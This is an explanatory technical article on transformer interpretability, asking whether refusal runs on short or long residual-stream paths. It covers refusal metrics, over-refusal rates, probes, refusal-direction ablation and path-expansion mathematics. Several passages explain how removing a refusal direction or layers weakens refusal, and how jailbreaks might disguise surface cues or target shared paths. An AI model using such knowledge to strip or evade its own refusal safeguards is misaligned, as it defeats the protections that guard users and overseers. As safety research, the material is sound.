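# Whether Refusal in Transformers Runs Through Short or Long Computational Paths

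## Refusal, the residual stream and what a short or long path would mean

Refusal means that a language model declines a request, typically because the request looks harmful. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests before releasing them, but many papers describe attacks, called jailbreaks, that get the forbidden answer anyway. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, want to know which parts of a network produce refusal. Knowing this could help explain how jailbreaks get past refusal and whether better training could stop them.

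Part of that answer depends on how many processing steps a refusal needs. Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers in which each layer adds its output to a running sum instead of replacing what came before. This lets information reach the output after only a few steps or after nearly all of the network's steps. A refusal that needs only a few steps would be a fairly simple reaction to the request, while one that needs a long chain could involve more interpretation and would have more points where it could fail. There may also be bypass routes, which skip the refusal computation and still carry an answer to the output. An attack might work by making the model rely more on them.

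### How a transformer turns a prompt into next-token scores

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The embedding, a lookup table learned in training, gives each token of the prompt a vector, often several thousand numbers long. These vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, which holds one vector per token position. Every later part of the network reads from the stream and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

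Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) do the processing. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much each earlier token matters to the current one, then adds a weighted mix of the information at those positions to the current position. In decoder-only transformers, such as the GPT and Llama families, heads cannot use information from later positions. Each layer runs many heads in parallel and sums their outputs. An MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

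Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out layer $l$ in a form equivalent to two additions:

$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + \mathrm{Attention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$

$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream entering the layer, and Norm rescales each vector before it enters a sublayer. The stream begins as $h_0 = \mathrm{Embedding}(x)$ for the input tokens $x$. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W^{out}$ turns the final stream $h_L$ into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, computed as $\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W^{out}$. A softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

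Each attention sublayer and each MLP sublayer counts as one block, so a model with 32 layers has 64 blocks. A path from the embedding to the output either enters or skips each block, and its length is the number of blocks it enters. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) introduced this way of counting for image networks with the same additive design.

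Before a user's request reaches a chat model, software wraps it in a template of fixed marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the residual stream at the last marker, and that marker is the same whether the user asks how to build a bomb or how to bake a cake. The information that makes the model refuse one request and answer the other must therefore reach the last marker from the request's tokens, and only attention heads can carry it there.

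### How models learn to refuse, and how researchers score it

A pretrained model continues text and has no settled policy of refusing requests until safety training gives it one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own replies, and a reward model trained on people's preferences scores them. Direct preference optimisation trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model.

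Some newer training does not aim at a yes-or-no decision. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes the method used for GPT-5. The reward penalises replies that break policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and otherwise rises with helpfulness. A model trained this way might decline to give firing-circuit values for a firework and then offer general safety guidance, and whether that reply counts as a refusal is partly subjective.

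Other refusals come from filters outside the model, so no path inside the transformer explains them. Anthropic runs classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5.1 that block certain requests, including some harmless ones. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test in which flagged science questions went to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, in the middle of a task. Experiments on paths need access to a model's internal activity, so they mostly use open-weight models, which researchers can run without such filters.

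The simplest way to measure refusal is keyword matching. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, and the refusal rate is the share of prompts that get such a reply. *INSEP* (2026) looks for 23 phrases, such as "I cannot" and "As an AI,", in the first 150 characters of the reply. Keyword matching takes little compute, but it misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases and counts gibberish as compliance.

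Judge models, which are language models instructed to grade replies, catch more. The judge in *INSEP* assesses whether each reply refuses, whether it is coherent and whether it makes a real attempt at the request. A separate classifier scores harm, so that the safety and quality verdicts come from different models. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point severity scale, from a direct answer to a shutdown that blocks even safe requests on related topics. Judges also have biases, so *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) uses two from different model families.

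A further score needs no generated text. Let $P_R$ be the total probability that the model assigns, at the last marker, to tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I". The refusal log-odds are then

$$\log \frac{P_R}{1 - P_R}$$

and a positive value means that a refusal opening is more likely than not. Log-odds move smoothly, so they register a weakening of refusal too small to flip any reply. They also cover a single token, and a reply can begin with "I" and go on to help. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, accordingly use log-odds for some experiments and judge labels for free text.

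On harmful prompts alone, a model that refuses everything would get top marks. Over-refusal is the name for declining harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas give the example of Llama-3-8B, which declined to help with a website for debatable content. They report an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, next to a harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that draw unsafe content. Anthropic likewise reports on both harmful and benign requests for its own models. Azizi, Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, combine the two sides in a single number, the refusal gap:

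$$G = R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}$$

Each $R$ is the share of prompts of that kind that the model refuses. The gap is zero if the model refuses every prompt or none. Azizi and colleagues discard broken replies before computing the gap. They count a reply as broken if more than a quarter of its three-word sequences repeat earlier ones, or if more than 2% of its neighbouring word pairs are the same word twice. Removing layers makes such a filter necessary, because a damaged model can produce text that neither refuses nor helps, and a judge may mark that text as harmful compliance.

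### Probes, ablation and the refusal direction

All of these scores describe behaviour. To study what a model represents internally, researchers use a probe, a simple classifier (often logistic regression) fitted to the network's activations. If a probe can separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the residual stream at layer 10, the information is present at that layer, but later blocks may not use it. This internal separation is called harm detection. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* treats it as distinct from refusal, so a network can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

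Ablation removes something from the computation to see what changes. The target can be a whole layer, a single attention head, or a direction in the residual stream. A refusal direction is one whose removal lowers refusal and whose addition raises it. The common recipe averages the stream over harmful prompts, averages it over harmless prompts, and subtracts. Scaled to length one, the difference is a vector $\hat{r}$, and the operation

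$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

deletes whatever the stream $h$ holds along it.

Azizi and colleagues instead subtract prompts the model answered from prompts it refused. The choice matters because most harmful prompts are also refused, so a harmful-minus-harmless difference may mix detecting harm with refusing. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also caution that a direction that changes behaviour when a researcher intervenes on it may not be one the model uses without intervention.

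### Three meanings of "shallow"

Writers on safety training use "shallow" loosely. A computation can be shallow because its path passes through few blocks, or because it happens early in the stack, say in the first five layers of 32. Safety training can also be shallow if it changes only the first few tokens of a reply.

Qi and colleagues use "shallow" to refer to output tokens. They compare a safety-trained model with one without that training at each position of a reply, and call the training shallow if the two differ mainly at the opening. They explain this first by the training data, since hardly anyone writes examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal. Reinforcement learning doesn't fix this, because a model that reliably opens with "I cannot" almost never produces the harmful openings that a penalty could correct. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety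 Alignment* (2026) attributes the same pattern to the tendency of generated text to continue as it began, and *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes it as the known condition of current models. These findings don't show how many blocks the model needs to produce "I cannot", which could be all 64.

Papers also use "deep" and "shallow" in other senses. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), depth is the distance into the reply. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) connects shallowness with the concentration of safety in a few heads or neurons. The "shallow alignment hypothesis" in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is that some later training changes behaviour more readily than knowledge. The more specific terms "short paths", "early layers" and "token-shallow training" are safer.

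Short and early are the easiest to confuse, but a head in a late layer can be on either a short path or a long one. For example, when a request contains the word "bomb", a head in layer 32 of a 32-layer model might raise the score of "I" at the last marker. If the head attends to "bomb" and reads only what the embedding put there, the path runs from embedding to head to output and has a length of one. If the head instead attends to the end of the request and reads a summary that the previous 31 layers built up, each working on the result of the one before, the path can pass through 62 blocks before it reaches the head, for a length of 63.

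The head sits in the same place and writes the same thing in both cases. A real head may well do some of each, since the stream it reads is a sum of the raw embedding and every later addition. Finding that a last-layer head matters for refusal therefore leaves the path length open. (The only shorter route is what Elhage and colleagues call the direct path, from embedding to unembedding with no block between. At the last marker it contributes the same thing for every request, so it cannot tell a bomb from a cake.)

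### Four hypotheses about refusal

Refusal might run on short paths, an idea that extends the argument by Veit and colleagues that image networks train mainly through their short paths. A few blocks would detect surface cues in the request and promote refusal tokens more or less directly. Removing layers at random should then do little harm to refusal. In a 64-block model, removing one random block leaves a path through 4 blocks intact 15 times out of 16, but a path through 48 blocks only one time in four. As more layers are removed, refusal should outlast skills such as arithmetic, if those need many steps. Ablating one of the few blocks that matter should cut refusal sharply, mostly by removing the block's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through later components. An attacker would only have to disguise the surface cues, with a paraphrase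 or a cipher, or outweigh the contributions of a few blocks.

On the long-path view, refusal comes at the end of a series of steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones. Some blocks process the meaning of the words, later ones identify what the user wants, and still later ones determine whether that breaks a rule. Refusal should then be among the first behaviors to fail as layers are removed. Many components should appear indispensable when ablated one at a time, mainly through indirect effects, meaning changes in what later components do. An attack could disrupt any step, and activity inside the network should resemble that of an ordinary refused request up to that step and differ afterwards.

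Both views could also be partly right, with a short path detecting harm and a long one turning that detection into a refusal. The title of *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) fits this general picture, but early and late are positions in the stack, and separate stages need not differ in path length. If the hypothesis is right, a probe should still separate harmful from harmless requests after removing layers has shrunk the refusal gap. Ablating a component of the later stage should reduce refusal without changing the probe's accuracy, while damaging the detection stage should reduce both. After a successful jailbreak, the model would still represent the request as harmful but would not refuse it. Bypass routes make the most sense under this hypothesis, because the answer only has to avoid the later stage.

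Refusal may instead depend on many parallel paths, each adding a little to the logits of the refusal tokens. Removing layers would then weaken refusal gradually. Ablating one component should change almost nothing, because the others still contribute and some may contribute more to compensate. Ablating a large group should weaken refusal far more than the single ablations would lead us to expect. An attack would have to weaken many paths at once or target something they share, which could be the refusal direction. If every path writes along that direction, removing it would block all their contributions, even though no single component is necessary.

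These hypotheses overlap enough to make some tests ambiguous. If ablating a head changes nothing, that is evidence against a single chain but not against short paths, because parallel routes can be short or long. Removing depth by stopping early and reading the output from an intermediate layer, a common method, cuts off every late block, including a last-layer head on a path of length one. A loss of refusal under early stopping is therefore equally consistent with a long chain and with a short path that ends late. Skipping a layer $s$ in the middle, which Csordás and colleagues do by setting $h_{s+1} = h_s$, separates the two better because it leaves the late blocks in place, but it also gives those blocks inputs unlike any in training.

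## How a residual network divides into paths of different lengths

Path lengths come out of a few lines of algebra. Veit and colleagues start from the rule for a single block $f_i$, which adds its output to the vector it received:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$$

With $x$ standing for the input $y_0$, applying the rule to three blocks in turn gives

$$y_1 = x + f_1(x)$$

$$y_2 = x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x))$$

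$$y_3 = x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)) + f_3(x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)))$$

The input $x$ appears eight times on the right of the last line, and each appearance starts one path. The first $x$ passes through no block. The last $x$ passes through $f_1$, then $f_2$, then $f_3$, so its path has length three. Veit and colleagues call this the unraveled view of the network.

Each additional block doubles the number of paths, because every existing path can either enter it or skip it. A network of $n$ blocks has $2^n$ paths, and a string of ones and zeros can identify each one. For example, 101 is the path that enters blocks 1 and 3 and skips block 2. The number of paths of length $k$ is $\binom{n}{k}$, the number of ways to choose $k$ blocks out of $n$, so the lengths follow a binomial distribution centred on $n/2$. A 64-block transformer has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ paths. One has length 0,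 64 have length 1 and 2,016 have length 2, while about 97% have lengths between 24 and 40. Older image networks such as VGG, which have no skip connections, have a single path through every layer.

These counts depend on the definition of a block. *Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) treats each attention head as a separate gateway, which gives $\binom{L}{l} H^l$ paths of length $l$ in an attention-only network with $L$ layers of $H$ heads. With 32 layers of 32 heads, the average path passes through 31 layers. If each layer is one block instead, the average path passes through 16. Since the number of paths at each length changes with the definition, it can't be evidence about which lengths matter. Which lengths matter depends on how much each path contributes to the network's output.

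### Linear networks, where the shares add up

Suppose each block multiplies its input by a fixed number, its gain, and that three blocks have gains of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. An input of 1 comes out as

$$(1 + 0.5)(1 + 0.2)(1 + 0.1) = 1.98$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight products, one per path:

| Path length | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 | 0.8 |
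| 2 | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Every part of the 1.98 comes from exactly one path. The short paths contribute nearly all of it, but only because the gains are small. With three gains of 2, the output is 27, and the paths of length 0, 1, 2 and 3 contribute 1, 6, 12 and 8 respectively.

If $n$ blocks share the same gain $g$, the average path length, weighted by contribution, is $ng/(1+g)$. For 64 blocks, that is 32 with a gain of 1, about 7 with a gain of 1/8, and just under 1 with a gain of 1/64. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, study block multipliers of this size for a different reason. They argue that the growing number of paths makes the output of a deep network explode, and that this is why such networks have needed normalisation. Multiplying each block's output by $1/n$ let them train very deep networks without normalisation, but with some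 loss of accuracy. Multiplying by $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead recovered much of the lost accuracy.

The same expansion works when the stream is a vector and each block is a matrix $A_j$. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, write the output of a linear network with $L$ blocks as

$$q = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,L\}} U \Big(\prod_{j \in S} A_j\Big) E$$

where $E$ is the embedding, $U$ is the unembedding, and $S$ is the set of blocks a path enters. One could measure each path's importance by the size of its matrix product. If transformers were linear, the question of whether refusal runs on short or long paths would reduce to working out these terms and adding them up by length.

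### What a nonlinear block does to the sum

Real blocks are nonlinear. Suppose a network has two blocks and receives an input of 0.8. The first block outputs half its input, and the second outputs $\max(0, z - 1)$, where $z$ is its input. The first block adds 0.4 to the stream, bringing it to 1.2. The second adds 0.2, so the network outputs 1.4.

The second block receives the original 0.8 along one path and the 0.4 from the first block along the other. It outputs 0 when given either value alone and 0.2 only when given both together, so the 0.2 cannot be divided between the two paths.

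Something similar could easily happen in refusal. An MLP neuron might activate only when the residual stream holds enough evidence of danger. Some of that evidence might come directly from the embedding of "bomb", and some from an earlier block that detected a request for instructions. If neither is enough alone, the neuron's contribution to "I cannot" depends on both paths, so it has no single path length.

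An MLP applied to a sum is generally not the sum of the MLP applied to each part, and the same is true of attention. A transformer layer therefore can't generally be multiplied out, like a product of numbers, into a skip term, an attention term, an MLP term and an attention-then-MLP term, and a circuit can't generally be treated as a small selection from a sum of feedforward chains. Trained networks may be close enough to linear for such a sum to approximate some behaviours well, but this needs measuring for each behaviour, and the approximation would fail at a threshold like the one in the example.

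A different method divides the output exactly. In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) run an image network with every possible combination of its blocks switched on, then use inclusion–exclusion to credit each set of blocks with the part of its output not already credited to its smaller subsets. In the two-block example, the output is 0.8 with no blocks, 1.2 with only the first, 0.8 with only the second and 1.4 with both. The first block gets 0.4, the second gets nothing, and the pair gets the remaining 0.2.

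Yan and colleagues also added up the outputs of all 256 switched versions of ResNet-18, an eight-block network. The sum was about 79 times too large and gave the same top class as the full network on only 0.6% of images. This failure alone doesn't demonstrate nonlinearity, because each switched network already includes all of its own shorter paths, so the sum counts those paths repeatedly. Even in the linear example with gains of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the eight switched outputs add up to 11.55. The inclusion–exclusion terms added up to ResNet-18's full output, within rounding error.

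These terms equal the path contributions only in a linear network. In a nonlinear network, the 0.2 credited to the pair requires both the path through the two blocks and the path that enters only the second. The method is also impractical for large models, since 64 blocks would require $2^{64}$ runs per prompt.

### Two exact statements about nonlinear networks

Gradients do divide by path. Let $J_i$ be the Jacobian of block $i$, the matrix that gives the change in the block's output for a small change in its input. By the chain rule, the derivative of the whole network is

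$$\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial y_0} = (I + J_n)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the skip. This is a product of matrices, so it expands into $2^n$ terms exactly as a linear network does. Veit and colleagues rely on this to measure how much gradient paths of each length carry in a trained network.

In the two-block example, the first block has a slope of 0.5 and the second a slope of 1, because its input of 1.2 is above the threshold. The total slope is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. The path of length 0 contributes 1, the two paths of length 1 contribute 0.5 and 1, and the path of length 2 contributes 0.5. Raising the input from 0.8 to 0.81 therefore raises the output by 0.03, from 1.4 to 1.43.

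But gradients describe small changes around one input, with every block active. Multiplying the slope of 3 by the input gives 2.4, well above the true output. At an input of 0.6, the stream reaches only 0.9, so the second block's slope drops to zero and no path through it contributes to the gradient. The path that enters only the second block has a slope of 1 at 0.8, but that block would output nothing if it received only 0.8. A path can therefore have a large gradient and still be unable to produce the behaviour by itself.

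Path terms can also cancel. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, writes a local change in output as a sum of signed contributions $t_\alpha$ and compares the square of the sum with the sum of the squares:

$$R = \frac{\left(\sum_\alpha t_\alpha\right)^2}{\sum_\alpha t_\alpha^2}$$

Two contributions of 3 and −2 leave a net change of 1 and give $R = 1/13$, which indicates heavy cancellation. Shu found that the role of a group of units depends on which output is measured. Weakening one fixed group of 384 units in an image transformer increased the average effect of a background edit on one pair of classes and decreased it on another. Shu also found that grouping units by coarse pathway hides much of the cancellation. A path that enters whole blocks is coarse in this sense, so a small total for such a path could hide large opposing effects inside it.

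At any point, the residual stream is also exactly a sum, though of block outputs and not of paths:

$$y_n = y_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(y_{i-1})$$

In the example this sum is $0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2$. The blocks need not be linear, because each term is the block's actual output given everything before it. But the sum has only $n + 1$ terms, and a late block's term can depend on paths of every length up to its position. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of terms in this unrolling grows only linearly with depth, and that it can't be directly expanded further when the blocks are nonlinear. They reach $2^L$ terms for a nonlinear network only by approximating the blocks and keeping a remainder. Veit and colleagues get $2^n$ paths without approximating the blocks because they count routes, which need not have separate outputs.

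### Treeified and factorized views

There are two exact ways to draw the routes without pretending that they add. The treeified view gives every path its own copy of the input. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, define it for a two-block network, which in the notation used here is

$$G(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2 + f_1(x_3))$$

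If all four copies hold the same input, $G$ gives the network's normal output. A researcher can change one copy, for instance to the corresponding input from a harmless prompt, and see how that path alone affects the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' formula does not require the output to be a sum over paths, although they write that residual networks "naturally decompose into a sum of paths". In $G$, $f_2$ takes $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, and their contributions are not separated afterward.

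In the two-block example, the output is 1.4 when all copies are 0.8. Setting $x_3$ to zero cuts the path through both blocks and lowers the output to 1.2. Setting $x_2$ to zero instead cuts the path that enters only the second block and also lowers the output to 1.2. Setting both to zero still gives 1.2. An experimenter who added up the single-path effects would therefore count the same 0.2 drop twice, once for the short path and once for the longer one.

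The factorized view keeps one copy of each block and draws a connection to it from the embedding and every earlier block. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) presents this view and the treeified view as alternatives to the usual picture, in which each component reads from one shared stream. The factorized view is exact because the input to any block is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier blocks. For a 64-block model, it has 2,145 connections, including those to the output, compared with $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ paths.

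However, changing one of these connections changes every path that uses it. Cutting the connection from block 10 to block 40 affects the path that enters only those two blocks, and also every longer path that passes directly from one to the other. The treeified view separates these paths, so it is better suited to questions about length. The factorized view is more practical for searching a whole model. Attribution graphs, which trace influence between internal features on a single prompt, also work with connections.

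### Jet expansions and the part left over

Chen and colleagues try to recover a sum of paths for nonlinear networks by adding an explicit correction. They use jets, which are Taylor expansions cut off after a chosen number of terms and treated as functions. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point, called the centre, using the function's value, slope and higher derivatives at that point.

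In a network with two blocks, the second block's input is the sum of the embedding and the first block's output. Chen and colleagues expand the second block around each of these and combine the results using weights that add up to one. That gives one term for the embedding's route into the block and one for the first block's. They then expand the normalisation before the unembedding in the same way. This gives four paths from input to output and a remainder, which is the original output minus the sum of the paths.

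The remainder matters, because in the example it is everything of interest. The second block is flat at both 0.8 and 0.4, with a value of zero and derivatives of zero. Every weighted combination of the two expansions is therefore zero, however many terms they include, and the remainder stays at 0.2. (Chen and colleagues assume smooth functions, and this one has a corner at 1. Rounding the corner very slightly would leave nearly the same remainder at low orders.)

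Their more general explanation is that the error depends on how far each part lies from the whole sum, and taking more terms does not reduce that distance. In the example, the parts lie 0.4 and 0.8 away from the true input of 1.2. For a linear network, the remainder is zero and the method returns the exact sum over paths. Dherin and Munn's expansion in the size of the blocks has a similar problem. Its two-block term is $F'_j(z)F_i(z)$, the slope of the later block times the output of the earlier one, where plain composition would give $F_j(F_i(z))$. With the example's numbers, that slope is zero at 0.8, so this term also misses the 0.2.

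These expansions are also not unique, because one can choose different centres, weights and numbers of terms. Chen and colleagues treat them as ways to rewrite a network, not as strict approximations. They report cosine similarities close to 1 between the logits of several GPT models and the logits of two simpler expansions, one of which has a single term per block. This is encouraging, but cosine similarity ignores overall scale, and neither expansion separates all $2^L$ paths.

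The method is most informative on very short paths. Leaving out every attention block isolates paths that link one token directly to the next, and Chen and colleagues used them to compare Llama-2-7B with its safety-trained chat version. The total probability on a list of toxic word pairs barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377, while a standard toxicity score fell from 21.25 to zero. Safety training seems to have left these associations in place and changed the model's behaviour by other means. This would be expected if refusal needs attention to carry the request to the last marker, although toxic word pairs are a narrow sample of what the model could say.

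### What transformers add

With $A$ and $M$ for the Jacobians of a transformer layer's attention and MLP blocks, the layer's gradient expands as

$$(I + M)(I + A) = I + A + M + MA$$

A path can skip a transformer layer, pass through only its attention, pass through only its MLP, or pass through attention and then the MLP. No path goes from the MLP to attention within the same layer, but the MLP's output can reach attention in the next layer.

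Attention also makes position part of a path. A path from the word "bomb" to the last marker has to say at which block it moves and to where, and two paths through the same blocks can pass through different tokens. For attention-only networks, Dong and colleagues derive an output of the form

$$\sum_{\text{path}} P_{\text{path}}\, X\, W_{\text{path}}$$

leaving aside a constant term. Here $X$ holds the token vectors, $W_{\text{path}}$ is a product of fixed weights, and $P_{\text{path}}$ is a product of attention patterns, the tables of how strongly each token attends to each other token. This looks like the linear case, but the patterns depend on the input, and through them the paths affect one another.

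With its attention patterns recorded and held constant, an attention-only model's output is exactly the sum of its paths, apart from normalisation. Elhage and colleagues used this to separate paths by length. They ran the model repeatedly with the recorded patterns, each time replacing what the heads added to the residual stream with their outputs from the previous run, so each run included paths one head longer. In a two-layer model, paths through two heads in a row contributed little.

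The same model still depended on two heads working in sequence. Its induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase by finding what followed last time, rely on an earlier head to record at each token which token came before it. The earlier head's output affects which tokens the induction head attends to but not what it copies from them, so holding attention patterns constant hides the dependence.

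When a last-layer head involved in refusal reads "bomb" straight from the embedding, the content it moves has travelled a path of length one. But whether the head attends to "bomb" rather than "recipe" may depend on 62 earlier blocks. Any description of the head's path length therefore needs to specify whether it covers the content, the attention pattern, or both.

Normalisation makes each path's effect depend on the other paths, even where every block is linear. Most of the operation can be merged into neighbouring weights, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, but the division by the size of the whole stream remains, and it rescales every contribution at once. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream is the refusal coordinate, which raises the score of "I", and the final stream is (3, 4, 0). Its length is 5, so after division the refusal coordinate is 0.6. If another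 path then adds 12 to the third coordinate, the length becomes 13 and the refusal coordinate falls to 0.23. The added path cuts the refusal coordinate by more than half without writing to it. Removing that path would raise the refusal score, so an experimenter could mistake it for one that opposes refusal.

Some newer designs alter the skip itself. Hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, and *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) gives the update as

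$$x_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,x_l + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}\,F_l(H_{\text{pre}}\,x_l)$$

where the learned matrix $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the streams between blocks. A path that enters no block at all still passes through every mixer, and *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) notes that the product of these mixers can grow rapidly with depth. The version in *mHC* (2025) prevents this by requiring each mixer to have no negative entries and rows and columns that each add up to one. With a single stream, that leaves only the number 1, and the ordinary skip returns. Counting blocks still works in such a model, but a path of length zero no longer means an untouched input. Most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly.

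## Which path lengths matter in trained networks

The path expansion gives the possible path lengths, but what each length contributes depends on what the blocks have learned. Veit and colleagues measured these contributions in 2016 on networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Their main network had 54 blocks, and for comparison they trained a 15-layer VGG network, which has only one path.

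Deleting any single layer from a trained VGG network, with no retraining, reduced it to the level of random guessing. In the same test on a residual network, most single-block deletions made no noticeable difference, and only the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution caused a modest loss. Error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted, from about 6% with none missing to around 20% with 10 missing, and performance dropped severely with 20 missing.

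Deletion mainly removes long paths, because a path survives only if it enters none of the deleted blocks. With $d$ of $n$ blocks gone, the surviving share of paths of length $x$ is

$$\frac{\binom{n-d}{x}}{\binom{n}{x}}$$

For the 54-block network, the formula gives these shares:

| Path length | 10 blocks deleted | 20 blocks deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 63% |
| 5 | 34% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.55% |
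| 17 | 1.5% | 0.005% |
| 27 | 0.035% | under 0.000001% |

The mild damage after 10 deletions is evidence of redundancy at least as much as of reliance on shorter paths, which is how Veit and colleagues interpret it. The deletions also remove 90% of the length-10 paths, yet the network still classifies about four in five images correctly.

Their next experiment measured gradients by path length. They ran a batch of images forward through the whole network. In the backward pass, they sent the gradient through $k$ randomly chosen blocks and along only the skip connections of the other $54-k$. Over 1,000 samples for each length, the gradient reaching the input shrank roughly exponentially with $k$. They then multiplied the average gradient size for each length by the number of paths of that length to get its total contribution. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which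 make up 0.45% of all paths.

The linear network with equal gains reproduces this range. If every block on a path multiplies the gradient by $r$, the contributions to the gradient centre on paths of length $54r/(1+r)$. For the centre to be 11, $r$ must be about a quarter, and nearly all of the total contribution then comes from paths of length 5 to 17.

Finally, they trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch, so that path lengths centred on 11.5. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full model, a difference that is not statistically significant.

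### How short gradient paths can train long computations

The retraining result is the best evidence here for short forward paths, because the forward pass was also limited during training, to chains of at most 23 blocks, and the network lost no accuracy. However, the task was only to sort small photographs into ten classes, and a chain of 23 blocks is still fairly long.

The gradient result is weaker evidence about forward paths than it looks. Veit and colleagues sampled paths only on the backward pass, after all 54 blocks had run. A short path could therefore carry a large gradient and still produce nothing by itself, as in the two-block example.

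Short gradient paths can also build long computations one step at a time. Suppose block 5 of a language model has learned to detect requests for instructions, and block 40 could improve the model's output by combining that signal with a mention of a weapon. The gradient that trains block 40 can reach it from the output through skip connections, without passing through any other block. The resulting computation runs through block 5 and then block 40. A later block can learn to use block 40's output in the same way, and enough of these steps produce a long forward chain even though none of them needed a long gradient path.

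A path can have a gradient of zero even when the output depends on it. For example, a chain of 40 blocks might end in a neuron that outputs 1 whenever the evidence of harm passes a threshold. If a request is far above that threshold, a small change to it leaves the output at 1, so every path through the chain has a gradient of zero. Breaking the chain would still switch the neuron off. The gradient totals for each path length also don't account for cancellation between paths.

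Dong and colleagues came closer to testing forward paths. They trained small attention networks on three tasks, summed the outputs of randomly chosen paths of a single length, and measured the accuracy of predictions made from that sum. Paths of length one reached over 80% accuracy at memorising random labels, 60% at sorting letters and 65% at finding the outermost points of a set. Longer paths did little better than guessing. They explain that attention averages vectors across positions, so repeated attention makes all positions look alike. They prove that, without skip connections or MLPs, the differences between positions shrink doubly exponentially with depth under certain conditions on the weights.

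MLPs slow this process, so the result may not carry over to full transformers. The networks also had only six layers. Each path kept the full network's attention patterns, so even the attention pattern in a path of length one could depend on earlier layers.

### What the later layers of a language model do

Language models also keep working when a single layer is removed. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) skipped each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn. Only the first layer was crucial, and skipping any other barely raised the model's loss on ordinary text.

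Csordás and colleagues measured how much each layer contributes, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. They divided the size of each layer's addition by the size of the stream it was added to. This ratio stayed fairly high through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop occurs partly because the stream grows as layers add to it, so an addition of the same size changes it less. The usual training penalty on large weights also makes later layers less likely to compensate with larger additions.

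The direction of the additions changed at the same point. Many layers in the first half of the network added vectors that opposed what the residual stream already held, which suggests they were erasing information, while layers in the second half mostly reinforced what was already there.

In one study, researchers skipped one layer and measured how much this changed what each later layer added, to see which layers depend on which. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later additions a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less, although it harmed the output at the current position about as much. They interpret this to mean that late layers do important work, largely independently of one another.

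Skipping a layer in the second half of the network only at the earlier positions of a text had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers near the top. This suggests that late layers adjust the prediction for the next token and compute little that later tokens use.

If refusal resembles these maths problems, the evidence of harm should have left the request's token positions by about the middle of the stack, because those tokens come before the last marker. Late layers at the marker itself could still be essential.

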